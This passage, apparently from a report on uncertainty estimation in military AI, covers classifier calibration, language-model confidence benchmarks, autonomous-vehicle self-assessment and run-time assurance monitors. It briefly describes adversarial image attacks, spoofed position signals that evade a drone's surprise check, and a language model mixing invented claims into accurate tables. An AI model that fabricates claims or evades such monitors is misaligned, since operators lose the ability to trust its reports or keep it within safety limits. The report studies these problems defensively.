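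The alarm still carried some information about individual images. Among the real images from the familiar angle, the most accurate copy was right on 92% of the unflagged images and 78% of the flagged ones, and the other three copies were also more accurate on unflagged images. But the share of images flagged was a bad guide to how well the network was performing overall.

The higher-angle images come closest to the Air Force case, in which a change of viewpoint accompanied a collapse in accuracy. There are only 114 of them, showing two vehicle types, so the figures are rough. Across all 50 copies, which differed only in their random starting values, average accuracy per vehicle type ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. A developer who had trained one copy could not have known whether it was one of the accurate ones. Copies that far apart must disagree on most of the images, so an ensemble containing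 both accurate and inaccurate copies would have shown that something was wrong, but Rainey and colleagues didn't test one.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

A commander may care less about a single image than about whether the tool still works this week. The obvious estimate of the tool's accuracy is its average confidence, which equals its accuracy if the scores are calibrated. Developers often correct the scores by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step. With two labels, dividing by 2 reduces a gap of 4 between the raw scores to 2 and lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. Developers choose the constant using labelled cases, so it suits the conditions those cases came from. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of calibration in satellite-image models, reports that Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections in 2019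 and found that temperature scaling often fails after even a moderate shift in conditions.

In tests on sea radar recordings, average confidence misjudged detectors' error rates by 32 percentage points, on a measure that gives high-error and low-error recordings equal weight. The estimate tended to be further off when the detector was doing worse. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report these results in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They used recordings that a Chinese naval university made on the coast at Yantai over three days in November 2022, as the sea went from fairly calm to rough. They trained each of eight detectors on a single recording of about a minute and tested it on the other 70.

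Their alternative compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. Suppose that 10% of the training cells (small patches of sea) contained a target, and that the detector now reports targets in 40 of 100 cells, with 95% confidence in every answer. Average confidence implies a 5% error rate. The new method pairs the 100 outputs with 90 "clutter" labels and 10 "target" labels as cheaply as it can, where the cost of a pair is the gap between the output and the label. Seventy outputs fit their labels at a cost of 0.05 each. The other 30 say "target" but have to pair with "clutter", at a cost of 0.95 each:

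$$\frac{70 \times 0.05 + 30 \times 0.95}{100} = 0.32.$$

The estimated error rate is therefore 32%. A refined version counts only the pairs whose cost exceeds a threshold, which the developers set using labelled data from the original conditions. It was off by about 2 percentage points in the two-class tests and by 6 with five classes, where average confidence was off by 38.

This is a large improvement and needs no new labels, but it depends on the real mix of targets staying close to the training mix. If an enemy fleet put to sea and 40 of those 100 cells contained ships, the method would still report 32% errors, even if the detector were working perfectly. The Yantai recordings came from one radar on one stretch of coast, which probably kept the mix fairly steady. Zang and colleagues point out that the method also misses errors that cancel out. If the detector mistook tankers for cargo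 ships as often as it mistook cargo ships for tankers, the totals would look normal.

### When an enemy attacks the classifier

An attacker can calculate a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that pushes a network towards the wrong answer. Some researchers hope that such images at least raise the network's uncertainty. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, using simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They trained a standard network on 5,208 images and ran each test image through it 100 times with dropout on.

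The network classified all the clean test images correctly, though with more uncertainty on some than on others. Lekhak and colleagues report attack results for a single image, of a grenade. Its uncertainty, measured as variance, was 0.22 before any tampering. Two attacks that altered the image over many small steps made the network misclassify it and raised the variance to 2.45 and 5.61, high enough for any sensible alarm to catch. Three single-step attacks also caused misclassification, but raised the variance only to 0.28, 0.43 and 0.56. A noisy image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.84, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the single-step attacks would have flagged that image too.

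The noisy images came from the training set, so the network had already seen them. Because the network made no mistakes on clean images, the experiment couldn't show whether its uncertainty rises when it makes ordinary mistakes. Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and warn that uncertainty may not rise in the same way under other attacks. For a deminer, whose worst outcome is a missed mine, the result is a reason to run a bigger trial on real images.

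In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), an attacker adds a few radar-reflecting objects to mislead a classifier that identifies vehicles in radar images. A network that represents its own uncertainty flagged over 80% of the attacked images and fewer than 20% of the ordinary ones. If 10 images in 1,000 were attacked, an alarm with rates of 80% and 20% would flag 8 attacked images and 198 ordinary ones, so about 4% of its warnings would be real. Forcing analysts to check about 200 images by hand could be nearly as useful to an enemy as fooling the classifier.

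### Scoring mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

Most researchers test separately whether a tool can spot unfamiliar inputs and whether it can spot its own mistakes on familiar ones, but an operator has to deal with both in the same stream of images. One detector might let through 10 unfamiliar objects and 90 of its own mistakes in a day, while another lets through 40 unfamiliar objects and 30 mistakes. The first would score better on a test of unfamiliar objects alone, even though it lets through 100 bad answers in total and the second lets through 70.

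Li and colleagues found this conflict in practice when they trained two otherwise similar networks on a standard set of small photographs, one in the usual way and one with a technique that pastes patches of one picture into another. The pasting slightly improved accuracy and made it easier to recognise handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but it made the network's confidence a worse guide to its own errors. When detection of errors and of unfamiliar images was scored together, the ordinary network did better.

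Their proposal gives each tool two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the answer is likely to be right. The tool accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. Precision $P$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of all familiar inputs that the tool both accepts and gets right. The joint score is the highest value that any pair of thresholds can give to

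$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On the small photographs, confidence alone scored 67.4 when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. Adding the best specialised familiarity score raised this to 67.7. When the unfamiliar inputs were very different, it raised the score from 57.0 to 59.2.

The joint score uses thresholds chosen after the answers are known, so it can overstate performance in the field, where a unit has to use the thresholds it arrived with. It also means that two thresholds can never score worse than one, since the second can always be set to let everything through. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds on unfamiliar photographs and then applying them to handwritten digits. The two signals together scored 26.0, slightly better than confidence alone at 24.4, but they could have scored 31.9 with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The ideal confidence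 threshold had moved from 0.93 on the photographs to 0.37 on the digits.

### Language models

Language models now draft plans and summarise reports inside military decision support systems. The usual way to get a confidence score from one is to ask it for a number between 0 and 100 along with its answer. Researchers often grade these numbers with the Brier score, where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

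$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and gives 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average, while someone who always gives 95% and is right 60% of the time scores about 0.36.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models, none of them now the newest, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with a minute per question and internet access. Five models did worse than honest random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. More computation before answering generally helped. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.141 on its low setting and 0.117 on its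 standard one.

Fifty of the questions asked about things that only someone present could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models mostly gave 25% confidence, which is correct for a blind guess. This is encouraging, but these questions are obviously unanswerable. Overconfidence was a bigger problem on questions that looked answerable, such as those asking for the exact word at a given place in a famous book.

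Newer models show the same unevenness. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several of them short questions about pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 erred in the safer direction, stating 89.3% and getting 97.1% right. An operator who saw "98%" from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro would need to know that Gemini made about five times as many errors.

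Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, also built a task closer to staff work. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. Every model was less accurate when the folder included irrelevant files than when it held only the files with the answers, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. With the irrelevant files included, the models got between 38% and 71% right on the questions that required five linked look-ups, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Several of the study's conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded, so the differences between individual models deserve less weight than the overall fall in accuracy.

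A cruder signal did better in that experiment. Some models used up their search allowance and had to answer with what they had found. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 88% of the cases where it finished searching and 44% of those where it ran out, though it ran out in only about 25 cases. Claude Fable 5 was right in 87% and 72%, respectively. A decision support system could log whether the model ran out of searches without asking it how sure it is.

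A model's stated confidence can differ more from its actual accuracy on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in mathematics, and then had it try. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine problems, or about 10%. Its estimates still had an AUROC of 71%, meaning that it usually gave a higher estimate to a problem it went on to solve than to one it didn't. Someone with a record of its attempts could have used the ranking and ignored the percentages. A headquarters that uses a model for planning rarely has such a record, because it carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone.

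Invented answers are harder to catch when most of the surrounding text is true. Sánchez describes an incident in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of figures along with made-up claims about how things were structured. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a single confidence score for a whole report is too coarse. Sánchez proposes tracing every claim to a source file that a person can open before signing.

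Another option is to have a second model check whether a text is faithful to its sources. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on this task better than older models' did. Changing the instructions also improved calibration substantially in every model tested. Calibration therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a military that rewrites the instructions after testing needs to measure it again.

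### What benchmarks can show

Many radar studies, including *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* and those by Rainey and colleagues, use MSTAR, a US collection of military vehicle images from the 1990s in which every vehicle is in the middle of its image. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) warns that networks commonly learn to tell the vehicles apart by the ground around them. Such a network could be accurate and well calibrated on the test images but fail when the same vehicle is on different ground.

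A related problem is that the experimenters choose the unfamiliar cases. Rainey and colleagues included photographs of household objects and pure random noise, and the alarm flagged them all, but this doesn't show that it would flag a camouflaged launcher. Harder cases, like the tankers in the coarse radar images, are more useful, but researchers find them only if they think to look.

An enemy deliberately looks for cases the detector handles badly. In the ship experiment, distance to the class average has a mean AUROC of 67% across the six cases. That would be a fair estimate of the detector's performance if the enemy sent unfamiliar ships at random. An enemy who had learned how the detector behaved would instead send the ship for which the AUROC was 48%, and would keep sending it for as long as it got through.

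## Simulations and trials of autonomous vehicles that predict their own success

A supply truck or surveillance drone needs a forecast for its whole mission, because one wrong turn early on can ruin the rest. In the main approach, the vehicle's software simulates the mission many times and compares the results with a standard that the user sets. In experiments, the software predicted less success on harder tasks, but most experiments took place in simulators, with vehicles whose model of the world was accurate apart from a few obstacles.

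### What DARPA asked for

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning program (CAML) in January 2019. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the announcement, called for systems that continuously assess their own performance in fast-changing situations and report it in a form people can easily understand. Program manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy in those conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

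Zhou's passenger needs to know both the accuracy and the length of each car's record. The second car is probably the better choice here, because even 99 right answers in 100 support a claim of at least 95% accuracy, at 95% confidence. This reasoning holds only if tonight resembles the earlier nights.

DARPA awarded four contracts worth $20.9 million in September and October 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. Raytheon BBN received $6 million, Teledyne $5.4 million, BAE Systems $4.9 million and SRI International $4.7 million. DARPA planned three years of research and a fourth year of demonstrations, some on military platforms. Universities also took part. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* records a grant of $135,030, and UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on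 Competency-Aware Machine Learning* describes research on how robots could model the competence of their own perception software.

The program's overall results are not public. DARPA's program page, *CAML*, marks the program complete but gives no results. A note from the Defense Department's operational test office, DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), names the project lead and restates the aims. Neither source shows whether the demonstrations on military platforms took place or whether any armed service adopted the technology.

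Some of the research is public, and the most detailed account comes from a group centred on the University of Colorado, which also received DARPA money. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, list four things that CAML teams had to measure:

- coverage, or whether a self-assessment takes in everything that affects competence
- correctness, or whether it gets the effect of each influence right
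- fidelity, or whether it predicts the level of performance accurately
- reliability, or whether the system then maintains that level

The Colorado group's published tests mostly concern fidelity.

### Simulating the mission before it starts

Israelsen and colleagues call their framework Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Their running example is a driverless truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A human dispatcher decides whether to send the truck.

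The truck's software treats the job as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations and actions, the probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of reaching each next situation from the present one after a given action, and a reward for each step. In one version the truck gains 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and loses 100 for every step on the way. An algorithm called a solver searches for a policy, or rule for picking an action in every situation, that gives the highest expected total points. The software can then use the probabilities to simulate the trip thousands of times and record how each one ends.

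The framework divides self-confidence into five factors.

| Factor | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How the simulated results compare with the user's standard |
| Solver quality | How the vehicle's plan compares with one from a trusted solver |
| Model quality | How well the software's model of the world matches what the vehicle observes |
| Alignment with user intent | How well the software's goals match what the user wants |
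| Past experience | How this vehicle and others have done on similar tasks |

Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed computations for only the first two. The other three are harder because they mostly concern how people turned a real task into a mathematical one. For user intent, the researchers know of no way to check whether the model includes everything the user cares about.

Outcome assessment starts with a number $z$ for how well a simulated mission went, where higher is better, and the lowest value that the user will accept, $z^*$. If $f(z)$ is the probability density of the simulated results, the upper and lower partial moments are

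$$U=\int_{z^*}^{\infty}(z-z^*)^{\alpha} f(z)\,dz, \qquad L=\int_{-\infty}^{z^*}(z^*-z)^{\alpha} f(z)\,dz,$$

and the ratio $U/L$ compares success with failure. With a finite set of simulated missions, each integral becomes an average over the missions. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much the margins matter. At $\alpha=0$ every mission counts equally, and at $\alpha=1$ each counts in proportion to how far it beat or missed the standard.

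Suppose that seven of ten simulated supply runs arrive 5 minutes before the deadline and three arrive 10 minutes after it. Counting missions gives 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Weighting them by minutes gives

$$\frac{U}{L}=\frac{0.7\times 5}{0.3\times 10}=\frac{3.5}{3}\approx 1.2.$$

A commander whose convoy leaves at the deadline, with or without the supplies, should use the first figure, because missing the deadline by 10 minutes is no worse than missing it by 1. The second figure is better when every minute of delay leaves a unit short of ammunition. By that measure, the expected time gained barely exceeds the expected time lost, but someone who saw only the 2.3 might think the plan had plenty of slack.

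Israelsen and colleagues prefer $\alpha=1$ and convert the ratio to a score between −1 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{U-L}{U+L}.$$

The supply run scores 0.08 on this scale. Other sets of ten simulated missions show what the score can hide.

| Simulated arrivals | On time | Ratio, counting missions | Ratio, weighted by minutes | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 early by 5 minutes, 3 late by 10 | 70% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
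| 7 early by 5 minutes, 3 late by 30 | 70% | 2.3 | 0.4 | −0.44 |
| 5 early by 25 minutes, 5 late by 5 | 50% | 1 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 early by 1 minute | 100% | no upper limit | no upper limit | 1 |

The weighted score is not a probability of success. A commander who read 0.67 in the third row as a 67% chance of arriving on time would be wrong, because the truck is late half the time. In the last row, the truck gets the highest possible score even though it arrives with only a minute to spare. Ten successes in ten simulations are also weak evidence that a plan is reliable, since a plan that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten about once in every 18 sets.

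Multiplying every margin by ten also leaves the score unchanged, so a low-stakes mission and a high-stakes one can get the same score. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separate thresholds for gains and losses, or higher values of $\alpha$. It would be simpler to show the commander the share of missions on time and the worst delays alongside the score.

A low score can mean that the task is too hard for any policy, not that the software is bad. In one set of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the truck followed the best possible policy for its model and still scored below zero, because the gang caught it slightly more often than not. A dispatcher needs to know that a task is this hard before sending the truck.

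### Checking the plan itself

A vehicle's computer often can't find the best policy in time, so it uses a shortcut such as looking only a few moves ahead. Solver quality measures how much the shortcut costs. The ideal comparison would be with the best possible policy, but nobody has that for a large problem. Israelsen and colleagues use a slower solver that they trust instead, and compare the rewards from the two solvers' simulated missions with a measure called the Hellinger distance:

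$$H^2=1-\sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of missions whose reward falls in range $i$ under each solver. The result is 0 if the two sets of rewards have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if the trusted solver succeeds in 90% of missions and the vehicle's own solver succeeds in 60%, $H^2$ is about 0.065.

The researchers then add a sign to show which solver did better, and scale the result so a trivial difference in reward doesn't look large. The final score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the solvers are equally good. The trusted solver is too slow to run on the vehicle, so the researchers trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict how that solver would do on a new road network.

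On a network of 13 intersections, solvers that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked 9 ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and solvers that looked 7 or 10 ahead did far worse. A truck using one of those solvers would have seemed ready for the large map if it had been tested only on the small one. Surprisingly, looking a single move ahead scored 0.83 on the large map, better than looking 4 to 19 ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that trucks that looked a little way ahead hesitated to avoid capture and accumulated penalties for delay.

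The two scores are most useful together. On the easiest of three maps, a truck whose software hadn't finished computing its policy got an outcome score of −1, the same as a truck on a map where capture was certain. A dispatcher who saw only the outcome score couldn't have known whether a truck needed more computing time or a different mission.

### A surveillance aircraft in the wind

Total reward is an awkward standard for a soldier, who has no reason to know how many points the software assigns to a crash. The Colorado group therefore developed generalized outcome assessment, which sorts results into ranked bins that mean something to the user. If $P(z)$ is the share of simulated missions in bin $z$ and $z^*$ is the lowest acceptable bin, the ratio becomes

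$$\frac{U}{L}=\frac{\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z)}.$$

The added 1 gives credit to missions that only just meet the standard. Suppose a soldier wants a drone to land with at least 10% of its battery left. Bin 1 is below 10%, bin 2 is 10% to 20%, and bin 3 is 20% to 30%. If two of ten simulated flights end in bin 1, five in bin 2 and three in bin 3, then $U=0.5+2\times0.3=1.1$ and $L=0.2$. The ratio is 5.5 and the score is 0.69. The score also depends on the choice of bins, and the same ten flights would score 0.6 with only two bins, "below 10%" and "10% or more".

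The soldier can ask for a separate score for each outcome, such as battery level, altitude or targets visited. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, tried this with a simulated surveillance aircraft. It had a 2.6-metre wingspan and was similar to the Raven, a small drone that soldiers learn to operate in ten days. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could, in calm air in one experiment and in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second in the other.

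The developers trained a neural network to predict what the aircraft would do next, using 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control movements, about 28 days of flying. The software used this network, rather than a hand-written model of flight, both to choose the aircraft's controls and to forecast how missions would end.

Conlon and colleagues report that the scores captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve mission-critical outcomes. This test was harder than the one with the doughnut truck because the software had to learn how the aircraft moves. But the 18 quantities the network used to represent the aircraft's condition included wind and not wing damage, so the experiment tested a hazard that the designers had anticipated. The developers also trained the network to predict 10 seconds ahead, so a forecast for a 60-second mission has to chain many predictions together,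 and small errors can grow.

Israelsen and colleagues show that the computing needed for the basic form of outcome assessment grows with the number of simulated missions multiplied by the number of steps in the longest one. A real Raven can fly for more than an hour. With the same number of simulations, forecasting an hour's flight in one-second steps would take 60 times as much computing as forecasting a minute's. More simulations might also be needed to cover the greater variety of things that can happen in an hour.

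### Forecasting again when something unexpected happens

A forecast made before departure can soon be out of date. The vehicle could repeat the simulations every few seconds, but that would waste computing time whenever nothing had changed. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, repeat them only when the vehicle observes something that its model considered unlikely. They measure this with the surprise index, which is the total probability of all the results less likely than the observed one:

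$$SI(e)=\sum_{x:\;p(x)<p(e)} p(x).$$

An index near 0 means the observation was very surprising, and one near 1 means it was expected. For example, the model might give a 50% chance of no craters in view, 30% of one, 14% of two, 5% of three and 1% of four. If the vehicle detects two craters, the index is 0.06, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.05, so the software keeps the old forecast. If it detects three, the index is 0.01, so the software simulates the rest of the mission from the current position and reports a new score. In this example, the software would make a new forecast at 6% of checks even if the model were perfectly accurate, because three or four craters would appear that often by chance.

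In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle had to deliver cargo to any one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could disable it, and dust made its movements less predictable. One version of the vehicle picked a destination at random. The second made a forecast at the start and went to the most promising destination. The third did the same but could reassess and change course on the way. Each version attempted 100 deliveries in each environment.

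When the obstacles stayed where the map showed them, both forecasting versions completed significantly more deliveries than random choice, and there was no difference between them. In the changing environment, the researchers moved the obstacles at the tenth step without updating the map. The version that reassessed did significantly better than both others in this environment. The researchers report no significant advantage there over random choice for the version that forecast only once.

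In a second experiment, the researchers added all the obstacles at one point and removed them at another, or did the reverse, running each version 100 times. Confidence fell when the route became harder and recovered when it became easier. The recovery matters because a system that can only lose confidence will eventually pass every job back to a person.

The vehicle's model in these tests was a copy of the simulator with an identical rule for how the vehicle moved, so only the location of obstacles could be wrong. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) tested the method on a real wheeled robot as well as a simulated one. The robot had to follow a route inside an area of 4 by 10 metres. In some runs its model included a patch of rough ground, which was made of sandbags in the real version. In others the patch was missing from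 the model, or an unexpected obstacle blocked the route. Predictions matched observations significantly less well in the runs with surprises, both in simulation and with the real robot.

Cameras around the laboratory supplied the robot's position, and printed tags identified each obstacle. Outdoors, the robot would have to locate itself and identify obstacles with its own sensors, and errors in perception would affect its forecast. Israelsen and colleagues also list this as a limitation, because their framework assesses decisions and assumes that perception works.

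A new forecast can also take a long time to compute. For the simulated robot, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds on average, while a full reassessment, made up of ten runs of a detailed simulator, took 46.17 seconds. The goal was to finish the drive within 60 seconds, but the researchers didn't count this computing time as driving time. A ground robot can stop and wait, but a fixed-wing drone can't, and in 46 seconds the aircraft in the surveillance study would have used up three quarters of its mission. A learned model may run faster than a detailed simulator. A bigger computer would also help, though a small drone has little weight or power to spare for one.

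Designers can set a higher threshold so that smaller surprises trigger a new forecast. Across seven thresholds, higher settings made the scores more accurate, but the robot spent more of the mission computing. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the robot's scores with those it would have produced by reassessing at every step. This comparison shows how much accuracy the robot loses by reassessing less often, but not whether it succeeds eight times in ten when its score is 0.8.

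In a demonstration, the software converted its scores, now on a scale from 0 to 1, into phrases for a human supervisor, played by the first author. It reported any score of 0.75 or more as "very good confidence". The mission in the earlier table that is late half the time would score 0.83 if the software weighted it by minutes, so it would get the same phrase, and a supervisor could justifiably feel misled. Experiments on operators would be needed to show whether these reports help people make better decisions.

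### When the model of the world is wrong

Every forecast in these studies came from the vehicle's own model. Suppose the model puts the risk of interception at 2% on each of five stretches of road. About 90% of simulated trips will succeed, since $0.98^5\approx0.90$. If the real risk is 20% a stretch, only about 33% of real trips will succeed. Running a million simulations instead of ten would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not correct the error in the model. The Air Force's missile-recognition program was overconfident in a similar way.

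The early studies did not examine what happens when a system's model of its task is wrong. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports on studies of outcome assessment and solver quality that assumed the model described the task perfectly. That was a reasonable way to start, but it excluded the most likely source of failure in war.

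Israelsen and colleagues responded to the objection in 2024 by pointing to two safeguards. The factors form a hierarchy, so a poor score for model quality should cast doubt on a high score for outcomes. And because a person sets the standard, the software can't lower it to get a better score. They concede that these safeguards give only "limited protection", since most of the data still come from the software's own version of the task.

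Neither safeguard helps much when the truck's forecast uses the wrong interception risk. The first requires measuring the model's quality from records of real trips, which a truck entering a new area doesn't have. The second protects against a bad standard, but the error here is in the forecast.

They therefore also call for checks against real results, using measures such as the Brier score. If the truck keeps predicting a 90% chance of success but succeeds 33% of the time, it scores about 0.55. A truck that correctly predicted 33% would get a better score, 0.22. The checks would expose the error only after enough real missions, most of which would have ended in an interception.

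Event-triggered reassessment is better because it can reveal a mismatch during the first mission. It works when the error affects something the software monitors and the software can then correct its model. In the experiment on computing demands, the robot's sensor identified the rough ground and the wall, and the software added both to the model before simulating again. If a wheel had been damaged instead, the robot's position might have drifted far enough from the prediction to trigger a new forecast, but the new simulations would still have assumed an undamaged robot. If the robot repeatedly departs from its predictions and the software can't identify the cause, it should hand over to a person or a fallback, whatever the new score.

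Some errors cause no surprise until it is too late to respond. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and instead ambush them in places that are hard to escape. An empty road looks the same with or without an ambush ahead, so the surprise index would stay high until the attack. An enemy who fed a drone false position signals that matched its planned route would also keep the index high until data from another sensor conflicted with those signals.

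A rival approach checks the designers' assumptions directly. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that tracks whether the assumptions behind its software hold before, during and after a task, and uses this to assess how well it can perform. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system rests on a huge number of assumptions, many of them unstated, and that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. A broken assumption also doesn't always cause failure.

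*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second level that estimates whether the robot's first prediction is correct. This could catch a robot that is regularly overconfident in a recognisable kind of situation. The second estimate has the same weakness as the first in unfamiliar situations, and a third level would have it too. Israelsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own framework. They write that an autonomous agent can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". That is a strong reason to pair such forecasts with an external monitor that enforces a fixed limit, such as a minimum altitude, whatever the vehicle predicts.

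## Trials of monitors and fallbacks that do not rely on self-assessment

A monitor that enforces a fixed limit can prevent an accident even when the system it watches gives no sign of trouble. The best evidence comes from F-16 fighters, where such a monitor watches human pilots and has saved at least 12 of them. The method works when engineers can express the danger as a measurement, such as height above the ground. It protects much less against a wrong label, which was the error in the Air Force missile test.

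### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance means attaching a separate, simpler monitor to a system, which takes over when the system is about to cross a safety limit. The most common design is called Simplex. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts:

1. A primary controller steers the vehicle. It can be a neural network or a person, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
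2. A monitor tracks measurements such as height and speed and compares them with a limit.
3. A backup controller keeps a simple manoeuvre ready, such as braking or pulling up.
4. A switching rule decides whose commands reach the vehicle.

The switch has to happen before the vehicle reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in states from which it can still stop in time, a smaller set than the states in which it hasn't yet crashed.

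The monitor calculates many times a second where the primary controller's next command would put the vehicle. If the backup controller could still recover the vehicle from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the primary controller does.

This argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so, unlike a count of error-free trials, it still holds after developers retrain the network.

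The proof holds only under certain conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and backup must run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the primary controller. If the primary controller, monitor and backup share a computer and it crashes, nothing is left to take over. *Certified Control* (2021) adds that the monitor's check must be sufficient to ensure safety. It cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the older, simpler 747, that keeps the aircraft within limits that suited the earlier design.

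Engineers can sometimes check the backup's plans during operation instead of proving the backup safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed the check. In the paper's case study, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

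Designers also have to decide when the switch should give control back to the AI. If it did so as soon as the danger passed, an AI that kept commanding a descent would repeatedly send the aircraft back to the limit. Designers can instead keep the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition or a person has looked at the problem.

Even then, run-time assurance makes a system safe without making it reliable. If a drone's AI keeps steering towards the ground, the backup may prevent every crash, but the drone may never finish a mission. The unit can still count how often the backup takes over, which gives it a record of trouble that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence.

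### The latest moment to pull up

Suppose an AI-flown aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet. It is descending at $w$ feet per second, the monitor and controls take $t_r$ seconds to respond, and the pull-up then slows the descent by $a$ feet per second every second. The lowest altitude at which the backup can take over is

$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\min} + w\,t_r + \frac{w^2}{2a}.$$

The second term is the height lost before the pull-up begins, and the third is the height lost during it. With a delay of half a second and a pull-up acceleration of 64 feet per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, the formula gives these results for an aircraft now at 3,000 feet.

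| Descent rate (feet per second) | Lost during the delay (feet) | Lost during the pull-up (feet) | Latest switch (altitude in feet) | Time left (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 78 | 1,128 | 18.7 |
| 200 | 100 | 313 | 1,413 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 200 | 1,250 | 2,450 | 1.4 |

An aircraft descending at 500 feet per second must switch to its backup by about 3,200 feet to stay above its 1,000-foot limit. If it is still descending that fast at 3,000 feet, it will break the limit whatever the backup does.

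The monitor also relies on a model, though a much smaller one than the mission simulators in the previous section. If damage or a heavy load halves the strength of the pull-up, an aircraft that switches at 1,413 feet while descending at 200 feet per second will sink about 310 feet below the limit. Engineers add a buffer to cover errors in the model, but a larger buffer makes the monitor interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

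A real dive can leave little time to recover. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how an F-16 pilot in the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness during a practice in April 2018. He stopped making control inputs when the aircraft was about 3,500 feet above the ground and descending at about 640 feet per second. At that dive angle, recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet, which the aircraft reached in about two seconds. The pilot pulled back on the stick at 406 feet, roughly three seconds too late, and died in the crash.

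### The F-16's record

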